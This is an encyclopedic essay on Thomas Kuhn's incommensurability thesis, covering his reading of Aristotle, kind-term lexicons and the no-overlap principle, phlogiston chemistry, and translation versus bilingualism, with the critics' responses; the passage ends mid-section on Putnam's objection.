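# Learning to think within a rival framework: translation, bilingualism and ideological Turing tests

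## What it means to understand a view one rejects

When people disagree about the basic concepts of a subject, each side often restates the other's position in its own vocabulary and refutes the restatement, which leaves the other side unmoved. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have studied a possible remedy, which is to learn the rival view well enough to think in it, without first agreeing with it. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, and to a summer he spent trying and failing to understand Aristotle.

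### Kuhn reads Aristotle

In 1947 Kuhn was a doctoral student in physics at Harvard. James B. Conant, who ran a science course for undergraduates outside the sciences, had asked him to prepare lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics. The lectures would focus on Galileo, so Kuhn turned to Aristotle's *Physics* to find out what people had known before him. Wray (2021), in *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?*, pieces the episode together from Kuhn's several accounts and quotes the two questions Kuhn had in mind as he read: how much mechanics the Aristotelians had known, and how much they had left for the seventeenth century to discover. They seemed to have known almost no mechanics, which left nearly all of it to be discovered.

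Kuhn (2024), in *Transcription of Thomas S. Kuhn's "Does Knowledge 'Grow'?"*, the notes for a 1976 lecture, recalled weeks of frustration with Aristotle's *Physics*. He could follow the words, at least in translation, but could not see why anyone would have said such implausible things. He did not write Aristotle off as a dreadful physicist, because Aristotle's work on living things was first-rate and a great many people had taken the *Physics* seriously for a very long time. Then one day, as he looked up from his desk and out of the window, the pieces fell into a new order. Aristotle now looked like a very good physicist, of a kind Kuhn had not imagined possible.

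Much of this depended on one word, *kinesis*. Translators render it as "motion", which anyone who has learned physics from Newton takes to mean change of position, but Aristotle meant change in general. In *Physics*, he defines motion as the fulfilment of what exists potentially, in so far as it exists potentially, and his examples include learning, doctoring, ripening and ageing as well as rolling and leaping. This is gibberish as a definition of displacement, but it makes sense as an account of change. Bricks and timber, for example, have the capacity to become a house. Building is that capacity at work, and once the house stands, the capacity is used up and the change is over.

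Other doctrines then became easier to take seriously. If a falling stone and a growing acorn are both cases of change, it is reasonable to look for the same pattern in both. Acorns turn into oaks, but oaks do not turn back into acorns. Sick people often recover unaided, while it seems to take an outside cause to make them ill. On this view, change left to itself moves towards a natural state, as a stone does when it falls towards the centre of the universe. Kuhn had thought it ridiculous that stones have a natural place, but he no longer did once he saw the idea as part of a general theory of change.

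Understanding Aristotle's physics did not make Kuhn believe it. In a 1977 preface, which Wray quotes, he wrote that he "did not become an Aristotelian physicist" but had "to some extent learned to think like one".

### Four abilities that pass for understanding

"Understanding a view" can mean at least four things, and a person may have some without the rest. For example, a student might want to know what an Aristotelian would make of a heavy stone swinging on a chain.

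The student may be able to repeat Aristotelian claims, for instance that heavy bodies belong at the centre of the universe or that a void is impossible. The student may also be able to give the arguments for them. In Kuhn's reconstruction of the argument against the void, a body is neutral matter with qualities impressed on it, so there must be matter wherever a body could be. Since a body could be anywhere in space, space without matter is a contradiction in terms. Kuhn had got roughly this far while he was still struggling to make sense of Aristotle. He could identify Aristotle's arguments, and he found them easy to fault.

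Neither ability helps much with the stone on the chain if the student's stock of claims and arguments doesn't mention one. To *predict* what an Aristotelian would say, the student has to reason that the stone is a heavy body on its way down to its natural place, that the chain hinders it, and that the thing to explain is why it takes so long to come to rest. An adherent *sees* a body falling slowly under constraint without having to work this out, just as a Newtonian sees a pendulum that repeats its swing. Kuhn draws this contrast in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

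Fluency in a view here means being able to describe new cases, draw inferences about them and judge them as a competent adherent would, without having to believe the view. Being able to repeat the view or argue for it isn't enough, because someone with a good memory can do both.

Understanding a rival view requires seeing cases as its adherents do, as well as predicting their verdicts, because people can learn concepts from examples without learning rules for applying them. In *On Thomas Kuhn's Philosophical Significance*, Hoyningen-Huene (1998) describes how his son Alexander, at about twenty months, learned the German words for truck, bus and tram. The adults said "yes, this is a truck" or "no, this is not a tram" without mentioning any features of the vehicles, and he soon used all three words correctly. A little later, in a garden from which he could not see the road, he heard an engine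 and called out "Bus! Bus!" He had learned a similarity that nobody had described to him and extended it from sights to sounds. On Kuhn's account, scientists learn much of their work this way, from solved examples and with few definitions. If so, an outsider who predicts their verdicts from a list of rules will eventually meet a case that the rules do not cover, and the adherents cannot supply the missing rule because they never had one.

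It is less obvious whether someone can see things as an adherent does without sharing the belief. In 1962 Kuhn wrote that before two scientific camps can communicate fully, one or the other must convert. The summer he spent reading Aristotle is a counterexample, or close to one, and his later work allowed for such cases. In a 1969 postscript he distinguished translating a theory into one's own language from making it one's own. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), he compared the historian of an old science to a bilingual, who can use two languages without always being able to translate between them.

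### The moment of insight as evidence

The fact that Kuhn's jaw dropped is only weak evidence that he had understood Aristotle. Byrne (2020), in *Kuhn, Paradigms, and Aristotle’s Physics*, argues that Kuhn got the principles of Aristotle's physics badly wrong. Kuhn held that for Aristotle a body's place is one of its qualities, like its colour or warmth, so a change of place is a change of quality. Byrne replies that a moving body keeps its qualities but leaves its place behind, since otherwise another body could not take over that place. Aristotle also lists place and quality as separate categories.

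The *Physics* supports Byrne here. In the chapter that defines motion, Aristotle lists substance, quantity, quality and place as four separate respects in which things change. The same chapter supports Kuhn on the wide sense of "motion", since it treats locomotion as one of several kinds of change. So Kuhn's insight was partly right and partly wrong, and he could not have told which part was which from the experience of having it.

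Kuhn knew of a better check, which was to test understanding by prediction. He said in 1976 that a new way of reading sometimes lets the historian infer what else the author ought to have believed and where he probably wrote it down, and that the historian then looks there and finds it. Aristotle was Kuhn's most famous case of understanding an alien view, but the typescript of the lecture said that he had not had this kind of confirmation with Aristotle. He crossed out that remark, though it appears in a 1980 version.

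### Frameworks and single facts

Kuhn had to learn a framework, not just a list of Aristotle's opinions. A framework is a connected set of concepts, beliefs and standards of evidence that a community uses to describe and judge a subject. Scientific paradigms, religious and moral traditions, and political worldviews are all frameworks. "Paradigm" was Kuhn's own word, and he used it loosely. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, notes that in its broad sense it covered a network of commitments to instruments and methods as well as to theories and concepts.

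The important word in the definition is "connected". Kuhn's 1976 lecture gives an everyday example of a question about a single fact. A man believes he left his raincoat in the garage, looks there, and finds it. Two people who disagreed about where the raincoat was could settle the matter the same way. They agree on what a raincoat is and what would count as finding one, and hardly anything else either of them believes depends on the answer.

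Suppose an Aristotelian gives up only one doctrine, the impossibility of a void. Space could then extend beyond matter, and the universe could be infinite. An infinite universe has no centre, so heavy bodies would have no natural place. This removes the explanation of why stones fall and undermines the astronomy that puts the earth in the middle. Kuhn called such doctrines the core of a theory, the parts that nobody can change individually without disrupting others. He called the rest the periphery, where adherents can change their minds with little effect on the theory. For example, many of Aristotle's successors were dissatisfied with his suggestions about what keeps a thrown object moving after it leaves the hand. They developed another account, which became standard from the fourteenth century until Galileo, and they remained Aristotelians. Kuhn doubted that anyone could draw a sharp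 line between core and periphery, but the distinction is still a useful caution, since many disputes between members of rival camps concern the periphery and need no special treatment.

When the core is at stake, each side weighs evidence with concepts and standards that belong to its own core. Kuhn called this incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that the word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure, meaning that no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both applied the term to scientific theories.

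Kuhn claimed that supporters of competing paradigms always talk at least slightly past each other, for three reasons. First, they disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it didn't explain why particles attract each other, which they thought a theory of motion had to do. Second, they use the same words differently. Those who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves meant by "earth", in part, something that stays where it is. Third, they see different things when they look in the same direction, as with the stone on its chain. Kuhn even said that they work "in different worlds", in a sense that he admitted he could not explain further.

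Kuhn repeatedly denied the view, which many philosophers attributed to him, that rival theories cannot be compared and scientists choose between them for no good reason. Incommensurability does not imply this, since even incommensurable lengths can be compared in geometry. The diagonal of a square shares no unit with the side, but it is longer by a factor of √2 (about 1.41), which can be calculated to any precision. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn said outright that Newton's mechanics improves on Aristotle's as an instrument for solving puzzles. He held that accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness are good reasons for preferring a theory, though two competent scientists may weigh them differently without either necessarily being mistaken.

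Kuhn also narrowed his claim of incommensurability over the following decades. Sankey shows that he dropped differences of standards and perception from it and kept a point about translation. In this later sense, two theories are incommensurable when there is no common language into which both can be translated without loss. The problem affects only certain clusters of terms, which Kuhn tried to identify with his theory of lexicons, or structured vocabularies. He insisted that he had never meant more than a partial difference in meaning. Sankey finds this far from obvious in the original text, and it is hard to disagree, since its talk of different worlds does not suggest that only a few terms are at issue.

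### What may happen to belief

Someone who becomes fluent in a framework they began by rejecting may adopt it, which is conversion. Kuhn took an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined the philosopher G. E. Moore talking with a king whose teachers have always told him that the world began with his own birth. Wittgenstein doubted that Moore could prove the king wrong, but thought Moore might still convert him, and the king would then look at the world in a different way.

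Someone who comes to understand a rival framework may still reject it, now for better reasons. Principled disagreement means rejecting a framework after understanding it in its holders' own terms and identifying where it diverges from one's own. A Newtonian who understands Aristotle this way can do more than say he was wrong about falling stones. Aristotelians treat movement from one place to another as a change, like falling ill or recovering, which needs the same sort of explanation as other changes, whereas Newtonians treat steady motion in a straight line as a state in which a body continues. Much of their disagreement about stones and projectiles follows from this difference.

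Kuhn's attitude to Aristotle looks like principled disagreement, but it was an easy case. He had no living Aristotelian physicists to argue with him or correct him, and three centuries of successful physics supported his rejection of Aristotle's views. Reading Aristotle that summer also changed his beliefs about science, though not about falling bodies. According to Wray, he had begun by assuming that scientific knowledge grows more or less by addition, and came away convinced that it does not. He then gave up physics for the history of science.

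A person can also believe a theory without becoming fluent in it. In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn described scientists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age and were fully persuaded, but never felt at home in the new theory. They used it as foreigners and depended on natives for whom it was second nature.

Kuhn thought that nobody goes native in a theory by deciding to. At some point while learning to translate, the learner finds that he has "slipped into the new language" without having made a decision. Kuhn did not regard this as a fault, and he supposed that good reasons would usually have led up to it. But the process he describes could also happen without them. Someone who spends a year among the books and friends of the other side may come to find its assumptions natural merely because they have become familiar, without learning anything that bears on whether they are true.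 This is unwarranted drift, though the person may well believe he was converted on the merits.

Learning to think like one's opponents may lead to conversion, principled disagreement or drift, and these outcomes call for very different attitudes to the advice to do so. Which outcome to expect depends on what fluency in a view requires, how anyone can check that a person has it, and what it does to belief. One proposed check is the ideological Turing test, in which the holders of a view judge whether an outsider's statement of it could pass for one of their own.

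## Kuhn's lexicons: why some statements cannot be translated

The later Kuhn claimed that no common language can express two incommensurable theories without loss, even though translators cope with difficult texts every day. In "The Road Since Structure", his 1990 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, he attributed the loss to kind terms, words that sort things into kinds, such as "planet", "gold" and "dog". Kuhn called the kind terms that a community shares, together with the relations between them, the community's lexicon.

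### How people learn kind terms

Kuhn said that grammar roughly identifies kind terms in English. They take the indefinite article, as in "a planet", or combine with a noun that does, as in "a gold ring". They include terms for artefacts and social kinds as well as for kinds found in nature.

In a 1993 essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, Kuhn said that most of these terms belong to contrast sets, whose members a learner has to master together. Someone who cannot tell liquids from solids and gases, for example, has not learned the word "liquid". Mladenović (2022), in the *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's posthumous *Last Writings*, gives the example of a child who, to recognise swans, has to learn that swans are not ducks and that both are fowl.

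Other terms are learned along with laws. Physics students learn the meanings of "force", "mass" and "weight" together, by applying laws to examples, rather than learning the meanings before the laws. A spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it (Hooke's law), so students can use one to measure forces, including the weight of a body hanging from it. Newton's second law, F = ma, then connects force with mass through acceleration.

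Learners take on beliefs along with words. Someone who uses "swan" properly already expects unseen swans to behave like familiar ones. Speakers need not agree on everything about swans, or even recognise them by the same features, but Kuhn thought they must share the structure of the lexicon, that is, which kinds exclude each other and which kinds include others.

### The no-overlap principle

Kuhn held that this structure obeys a rule, the no-overlap principle. Two kind terms of one lexicon may share members only if one kind falls under the other, as a species falls under a genus. No dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring, but every dog is an animal. If A and B are the sets of things to which two kind terms apply, then

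A ∩ B = ∅, or A ⊆ B, or B ⊆ A.

In other words, the sets are either disjoint or nested, though this is slightly looser than Kuhn's own wording. All puppies are dogs, so the sets nest, but Mizrahi points out in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that a puppy is not a species of dog.

The rule exists because kind terms carry expectations. If a thing belonged to two kinds, neither of which fell under the other, people would have two sets of expectations about it, and these might conflict. European naturalists faced this problem with the platypus in the eighteenth century. It has fur and feeds its young on milk, like a mammal, but it also has webbed feet and a beak like a duck's, and it lays eggs. They could not tell whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax. Inventing the word "platypus" did not help, because the new kind fit nowhere in the existing classification, so zoologists had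 to change part of it. They now count the platypus as a monotreme, a mammal that lays eggs, so laying eggs no longer rules an animal out as a mammal.

### Two sets of planets

Kuhn's best scientific example is the word "planet". For Ptolemy, the astronomer of the second century who put the earth at the centre of the universe, the planets were the bodies that wander among the fixed stars. For Copernicus they were the bodies that circle the sun. The two sets are:

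P (Ptolemy) = {Sun, Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn}

C (Copernicus) = {Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn}

P and C share five members (Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn), but neither set contains the other. Only P includes the sun and the moon, which Copernicus reclassified as a star and a satellite, and only C includes the earth.

Suppose a follower of Ptolemy wants to report Copernicus fairly and adds a second kind term, "planet*", for the members of C. This breaks the principle, because Mars is now both a planet and a planet*, and neither kind contains the other. The expectations attached to the two terms also conflict. Planets circle a stationary earth, while planets* circle the sun and include the earth, so the earth would have to be both at rest and in motion.

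The astronomer could instead keep the old word and say "planets travel around the sun". But in Ptolemy's lexicon the sun is a planet, so the sentence implies that the sun travels around itself. Listing the six bodies by name avoids this but loses Copernicus's claim that they form a kind. When astronomers found Uranus in 1781 and classed it as a planet, they could expect it to circle the sun, but a list of six names gives no reason to expect this. The remaining option is to replace the old term with the new one, but the astronomer is then abandoning this part of Ptolemy's lexicon rather than translating into it.

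### Why the failure is local

Kuhn took a more everyday example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "The cat sat on the mat." French has *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette* for different floor coverings, and on any given occasion one of them will do. But no single French sentence is true on exactly the occasions when the English one is. Listing all three words does not help, because a *tapis* may also be a carpet, and a cat on a carpet is not on a mat.

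The example also shows that such a failure may matter little. A French speaker can learn what English speakers count as a mat, and the word "cat" is easy to translate. Kuhn thought that differences between scientific lexicons were similarly local. Any two lexicons must overlap in major ways, or a member of one community would have no basis for learning the other's. Both sides can make the same statements and weigh evidence for them in the same way where their lexicons match, but the same words may express different statements where the lexicons differ. Strong evidence for one of those statements need not support the other.

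The philosopher Donald Davidson was suspicious of Kuhn's idea because Kuhn himself had described pre-revolutionary science brilliantly in modern language, which suggested that the old theories were translatable all along. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, replies that translation fails only for part of the vocabulary, and that people can understand a statement in another language without being able to translate it. For example, anyone can explain in modern English which bodies Ptolemy counted as planets. The explanation teaches a reader to use Ptolemy's word, as a bilingual would, but does not provide a modern word with the same meaning.

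### Revolutions and the formation of species

In 1962 Kuhn described a scientific revolution as the replacement of one paradigm by another. By 1990 he thought that a revolution usually leaves more fields of research than before. Some split off from a parent, as specialties have repeatedly done from philosophy and medicine. Others, such as physical chemistry and molecular biology, start where two fields overlap. These seldom merge with either parent, though people often welcome them as a reunification of the sciences. Each gets its own journals, societies and university chairs, and a lexicon that differs in places from its neighbours'.

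Kuhn compared the formation of new specialties to the formation of new species. Both kinds of split are hard to recognise until some time afterwards and impossible to date exactly. On his account, a specialty stays separate because its different lexicon prevents full communication with outsiders, much as a species stays separate because its members do not breed with outsiders. Incommensurability therefore holds between neighbouring specialties of the same period as well as between an old theory and its successor.

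Kuhn accepted this view reluctantly, because it implies that unifying knowledge may be impossible. But he also suspected that the separation is useful, because many specialties with their own conceptual tools can together solve more puzzles than a science with one vocabulary could. He did not say how to test this. The analogy also obscures a difference that matters for studying disagreement. Ptolemy and Copernicus gave rival accounts of the same sky, whereas two specialists who classify the same molecules differently may just be asking different questions about them.

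### Kuhn's last position

When Kuhn died in 1996, he had drafted five of the nine planned chapters of his book on these questions, *The Plurality of Worlds*, and part of a sixth. The drafts appeared in *Last Writings*. According to Mladenović, who edited the volume, Kuhn came to see incommensurability as ubiquitous but local, occurring between cultures, everyday languages and social groups, with scientific theories as a special case.

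Kuhn also came to think that scientists in the middle of a dispute can always understand their opponents, because they share their training and most of their beliefs. In 1962 he had thought that they always talk past each other to some degree. In his later view, the differences build up over time, and only a historian looking back over a long period sees a sudden and complete break. If that view is right, people who want to understand a living opponent have an easier task than Kuhn had with Aristotle.

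Kuhn was less sure of the no-overlap principle in his late drafts. He distinguished natural kinds, which people sort by similarity, from artefactual kinds, which they sort by function. He also identified "singletons", terms such as "mass" and "force" that have no contrast set and no place on a tree of kinds. He sometimes wrote that the principle governs singletons too, but in some of his notes he seems to doubt that it covers all of them. This is a serious gap, because he thought singletons were the main source of incommensurability between scientific communities far apart in time. Newton's mass differs from Einstein's, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the two to overlap as two lists of planets do.

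### Kinds that do overlap

Many ordinary scientific kinds also break the rule. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points to the periodic table. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also group them by column into families. These divisions cut across each other. Nitrogen and bismuth are in the same family, but nitrogen is a nonmetal and bismuth is a metal, and most metals are in other families. In biology, some mammals are carnivores, but not all, and many carnivores are not mammals. Scientists use all of these kinds to state informative generalisations.

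The philosopher Ian Hacking, who stated Kuhn's principle more formally, had noticed one such case. Arsenic is a poisonous mineral and hemlock a poisonous plant, so "poison" cuts across "mineral" and "vegetable". Hacking proposed to exclude "poison" by counting a kind as scientific only if there is almost endlessly more to discover about it. McDonough replies that metals pass this test if anything does, and that an account of scientific kinds should fit the kinds scientists use.

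Kuhn's defenders could apply the principle only within each contrast set. No mammal is a bird and no metal is a nonmetal, but each could also belong to kinds in other sets. A lexicon could then sort the same things in several ways, and it is no longer clear why a follower of Ptolemy could not add Copernicus's planets as another way.

McDonough's solution is to split the principle in two. Kinds within one theory may overlap, but two theories are incompatible when the kinds of one cut across the kinds of the other. This fits the planets, but it can't be the whole explanation. The overlap between metals and families is harmless within chemistry, and it would have been just as harmless if rival schools of chemists had come up with the two groupings. In the case of the planets, the two kinds conflict because they come with contradictory expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains Kuhn's view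 similarly, saying that a rival kind cannot simply be added to a lexicon because its members would then fall under two different sets of laws.

### Is the thesis well supported?

Mizrahi argues that there is no good argument for taxonomic incommensurability, the version of the thesis that concerns classification. The word "kid" is Mizrahi's counterexample to inferring it from the fact that a term refers to different things in two theories. "Kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, though nobody would call the two vocabularies incommensurable. The example does show that a difference of reference is not enough. But it does not answer Kuhn's argument about planets, because children and young goats are kinds that do not overlap, and one lexicon can therefore hold both, as English does.

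The example of phlogiston is more awkward for Kuhn. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, until Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen instead. Mizrahi suggests that they could have kept phlogiston and added oxygen. If metals lost phlogiston and gained oxygen when heated, that would have explained why some of them grew heavier. The term "oxygen" would then have supplemented the old lexicon. But these chemists would have adopted Lavoisier's gas without his theory of burning, which had no place for phlogiston.

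Mizrahi also objects that Kuhn generalised from a few chosen episodes, and offers a counterexample. The ancient physician Galen taught that blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through pores in the wall between them. Sixteenth-century anatomists could not find these pores. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey worked out that blood circulates. He knew that it must somehow get from the arteries to the veins, but was reluctant to posit passages that nobody had seen. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs under a microscope and showed that such connections, or anastomoses, exist. On Mizrahi's reading, Harvey was still working on problems that Galen had left, and the new theory revived an old concept that anatomists had dropped.

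In *A Reply to James Marcum's "What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?"*, Mizrahi (2015) sets out where two defenders of Kuhn's thesis differ. Lydia Patton held that the thesis rests on an inference to the best explanation, and denied that Harvey's work was a paradigm shift. James Marcum thought it was, because Harvey had merged Galen's two systems of vessels into one. Marcum also counted the historian's experience of discovery, such as Kuhn's with Aristotle, as support for the thesis. Mizrahi replied that such an experience can be mistaken, since the physicist René Blondlot thought he had discovered N-rays, which do not exist. This objection seems right, especially as Kuhn's own insight into Aristotle was partly mistaken. And if two defenders of the thesis can't agree on whether Harvey's work is an instance of it, such episodes are poor evidence for a general law of scientific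 change.

People who want to understand a rival view need only the weaker claim that lexicons sometimes clash, and the example of the planets is enough to establish it. Mizrahi thinks this claim would be only an interesting observation, with no power to explain or predict. It would still help people know what to look for when an opponent's general statements seem absurd.

### Comparing theories through what they refer to

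The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that two theories can refer to the same things even if their words differ in meaning. As Sankey explains, the objection relies on distinguishing a word's sense, roughly the description people associate with it, from its reference, the thing it picks out. "Mars" may have different senses in two theories and still refer to the same object. If the theories predict different positions for Mars tonight, they contradict each other, and an astronomer can check the predictions by observing the planet.

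Sankey adds that reference sometimes changes too, as it did with "planet". Since the 1970s, philosophers who raise Scheffler's objection have relied on a causal theory of reference. On this theory, someone introduces a word in the presence of a thing, and later speakers who inherit the word refer to the same thing, whatever they believe about it. The theory works better for single objects than for kinds. Pointing at Mars does not settle whether a new word applies to everything that wanders among the stars or to everything that circles the sun. That requires a description, which may come from a theory. More recent accounts combine causal contact with description, and Sankey judges that they leave little room for theories to differ radically in what they refer to.

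Philip Kitcher made a similar point about phlogiston in 1978. According to Kitcher, whom Mizrahi cites, the term "dephlogisticated air" referred to samples of oxygen, even though taken literally it describes nothing, since there was never any phlogiston for the air to lose. Modern chemists can therefore ask which of the old reports about that gas were true.

So people can compare theories without translating them. They can drop the word "planet" and check what each astronomy predicts for Mars, the sun and the moon. This makes Kuhn's claim about translation less alarming but does not refute it. Someone could test Ptolemy's predictions for every body in the sky without learning why he put the sun in the same class as Mars.

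### If the strict principle fails

The kinds of a single science often overlap, so the no-overlap principle is probably false as Kuhn stated it. Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, also tries to define incommensurability without relying on translation. Wang builds on Kuhn's 1990 remark that people should ask whether a statement is a candidate for truth or falsity before asking whether the evidence supports it. For Wang, two theories are incommensurable when central sentences of one are true or false in its own terms but neither true nor false in the other's.

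One of Wang's examples is the statement that one event happened before another. In Newton's physics, this is always either true or false. In relativity, if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them, their order depends on the coordinate system, so the statement has no truth value until someone specifies which coordinate system they are using.

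Wang's example from traditional Chinese medicine is less convincing. Wang says a Western doctor can neither assert nor deny that an excess of yin causes a painful spleen. But the doctor could deny it on the ground that yin does not exist, and might still have no idea which patients a Chinese physician would say it of.

McDonough doubts that classification or translation accounts for all the difficulty, and compares scientific traditions to card games. In panguingue, a form of rummy, players may lay down three cards of one suit in sequence, which canasta does not allow. An experienced panguingue player who takes up canasta may hold on to cards for a sequence, a mistake that a beginner would not make. Differences in scoring and in how a player goes out can cause mistakes too. The rules of canasta are easy to state in terms that a panguingue player understands, and the player already has most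 of the skills that canasta requires, but still makes mistakes out of habit.

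## Learning a second scientific language without translating it

In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn advised scientists on opposite sides of a revolution to become translators. By 1983 he thought they had to learn the rival theory's language instead, and that they might still be unable to translate it once they had. The new view allowed that a person could speak a framework's language fluently without believing what its adherents say in it.

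### The advice of 1969

Two chemists who keep misunderstanding each other over the word "element" cannot solve the problem by exchanging definitions, because each learned the word partly from examples. Kuhn proposed that they study the misunderstanding itself, first by looking for words that cause trouble between their two groups but not within either. They can then use their shared everyday language to find out what the other would see and say in cases where they would respond differently themselves. If neither dismisses the other's odd remarks as error or madness, they may in time become very good at predicting each other.

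Kuhn expected translation to be difficult, because it often produces very long and complicated sentences. He asked readers to imagine two French chemists, Proust and Berthollet, having to avoid the word "element" in their dispute over whether compounds have fixed proportions. He also thought that most people find translation threatening, and that scientists seldom continue it once they have converted their opponents or given up on them.

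In this account, someone who stops translating and starts thinking in the new language has converted. But Kuhn himself had learned to think like an Aristotelian without becoming one.

### Quine's linguist

Kuhn relied on the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine for his idea of translation. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist who sets out to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. In a passage that Dolan (1967) quotes, this "radical translator" can use only what acts on the speakers' senses and how they behave. A rabbit runs by and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", says "Gavagai" when the next rabbit appears, and sees whether the speaker agrees. But the speaker would agree just as readily if the word applied to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of a rabbit. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate,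 meaning that there are always alternative translations and nothing objective determines which is right (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

According to Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, Kuhn at first likened his own experience with Aristotle to the radical translator's, but later decided that Quine's linguist is learning a language rather than translating. A linguist who succeeds becomes bilingual, but it takes a further argument to show that a bilingual can translate. Kuhn complained in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that Quine took this ability for granted. Quine thought many translations would fit the evidence equally well, while Kuhn thought there were often none. For example, suppose the speakers call most but not all rabbits "gavagai", and some hares too.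 After a year the linguist might use the word just as they do and still find no English phrase that picks out the same animals.

Kindi quotes Quine's remark that it "makes no real difference" that the linguist will become bilingual. That seems right about Quine's own question, which was whether the evidence could single out one manual of translation. A linguist who has become bilingual may have no better evidence for a manual than before. But becoming bilingual makes a great difference to understanding, because the linguist can then follow the speakers without a manual, even when they talk about something new.

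Kuhn changed his mind partly because he changed what he meant by "translation". In 1969 he counted a long paraphrase as translation. Later he meant a nearly mechanical procedure that uses a manual to replace each string of words, in its context, with one in the other language, without turning a truth into a falsehood. Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, uses this change to reconcile Kuhn's two positions, and it removes most of the contradiction. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, presented in 1982 and published in 1983, Kuhn held that it is possible and essential to interpret an old theory in a later language, but neither possible nor essential to translate it. He still expected historians to explain old theories to modern readers, but no longer thought they could do it by replacing each old sentence with a new one.

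### What a glossary of phlogiston leaves out

Kuhn's example was the chemistry of phlogiston. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought a metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy substance, the metal's calx. In their view, heating a metal in air drove off the phlogiston and left the calx. Charcoal burns almost completely, so they concluded it was rich in phlogiston, and that heating the calx with charcoal replaced the lost phlogiston and restored the metal.

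A modern glossary might translate "calx" as oxide, "inflammable air" as hydrogen and "dephlogisticated air" as oxygen, which would let a reader translate many old reports accurately. But it has no modern equivalent for "phlogiston", and the uses of two related words have changed. Kindi explains that "principle" has lost all chemical significance, while "element" has acquired additional functions. A principle was an ingredient that gave bodies their characteristic properties. Phlogiston was the principle that made things combustible, and its presence in every metal explained why metals resemble one another more than their calces do. Kuhn held that a learner has to learn "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" together before using any of them.

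A person who has learned these words can draw inferences that the glossary does not supply. In the early 1780s the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the calx of lead in inflammable air. The air disappeared as lead formed, and he concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston itself. A reader with the glossary learns that hydrogen turns lead oxide into lead, which is correct but does not explain Priestley's conclusion. Someone who has learned the language can see why he reached it, because they expect whatever turns a calx into a metal to supply phlogiston.

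Khalidi doubts that people have to learn every word in such a cluster afresh. He is responding to the psychologist Susan Carey, who applied Kuhn's idea to young children. One four-year-old agreed that dogs have baby dogs but insisted that worms have no babies, only short worms. A three-year-old thought it funny that statues are not alive but "you can still see them", whereas Grandpa was dead and could not be seen. Carey suggested that the children's concepts of babies, animals, life and death all differ from an adult's. Khalidi replies that the first child may have the ordinary concept of a baby and a false belief about worms. Only "dead", which the children use both for what has died and for what never lived, seems to need a new word.

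By the same reasoning, a student of the old chemistry has to learn "phlogiston" and "principle" but can keep using "charcoal" and "lead" as before. This leaves fewer words to learn, but learning them is still not translation, because the theory's explanations depend on them.

### What it costs to be bilingual

Kuhn said in 1990 that bilinguals must always remember which community they are speaking to. A phlogiston chemist would accept the statement "lead is a compound", but a modern chemist would reject it. A historian who forgets which of them is listening will mislead people. The risk is greater than with French and English because the two scientific languages use words that look the same, so people may not notice the mistake.

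Bilinguals also cannot avoid the problem by pooling the two vocabularies. Kuhn allowed that they could "enrich" a modern lexicon with old terms, but in *Dubbing and Redubbing* he insisted that the added terms be kept strictly separate and used only for a special purpose. Otherwise the old and new expectations would conflict, as they do with the two sets of planets. A chemist who used "phlogiston" freely alongside modern terms would have to say that lead both is and is not an element. Historians who keep the word separate can say what a phlogiston chemist would say without asserting it themselves, so they can be fluent in the theory without believing it.

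Kuhn thought much the same applied outside science. The philosopher Richard Rorty had claimed that the Tasmanian aborigines and the British colonists had the same kind of trouble communicating as Gladstone and Disraeli, two rival Victorian politicians, only more of it. In *Rhetoric and Liberation*, comments written in 1984, Kuhn (2014) replied that Rorty should have compared the aborigines and colonists with the Whigs and the Tories, since a language belongs to a group. In both cases, he said, people can learn the other group's language and use it to talk to its members, but only by participating in its culture, at least vicariously. Kuhn offered no evidence that the two parties' vocabularies differed as the chemists' did, and parties that debate in one parliament may understand each other better than he supposed.

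### Can anyone understand what nobody can translate?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that Kuhn and Feyerabend contradicted themselves. He argued that if Galileo's notions are incommensurable with modern ones, they cannot be translated into a modern language. If they cannot be translated, modern people cannot understand them, and would have to regard those who held them as animals responding to stimuli. Putnam called it "totally incoherent" to say that notions are incommensurable and then describe them at length, as Kuhn and Feyerabend did.

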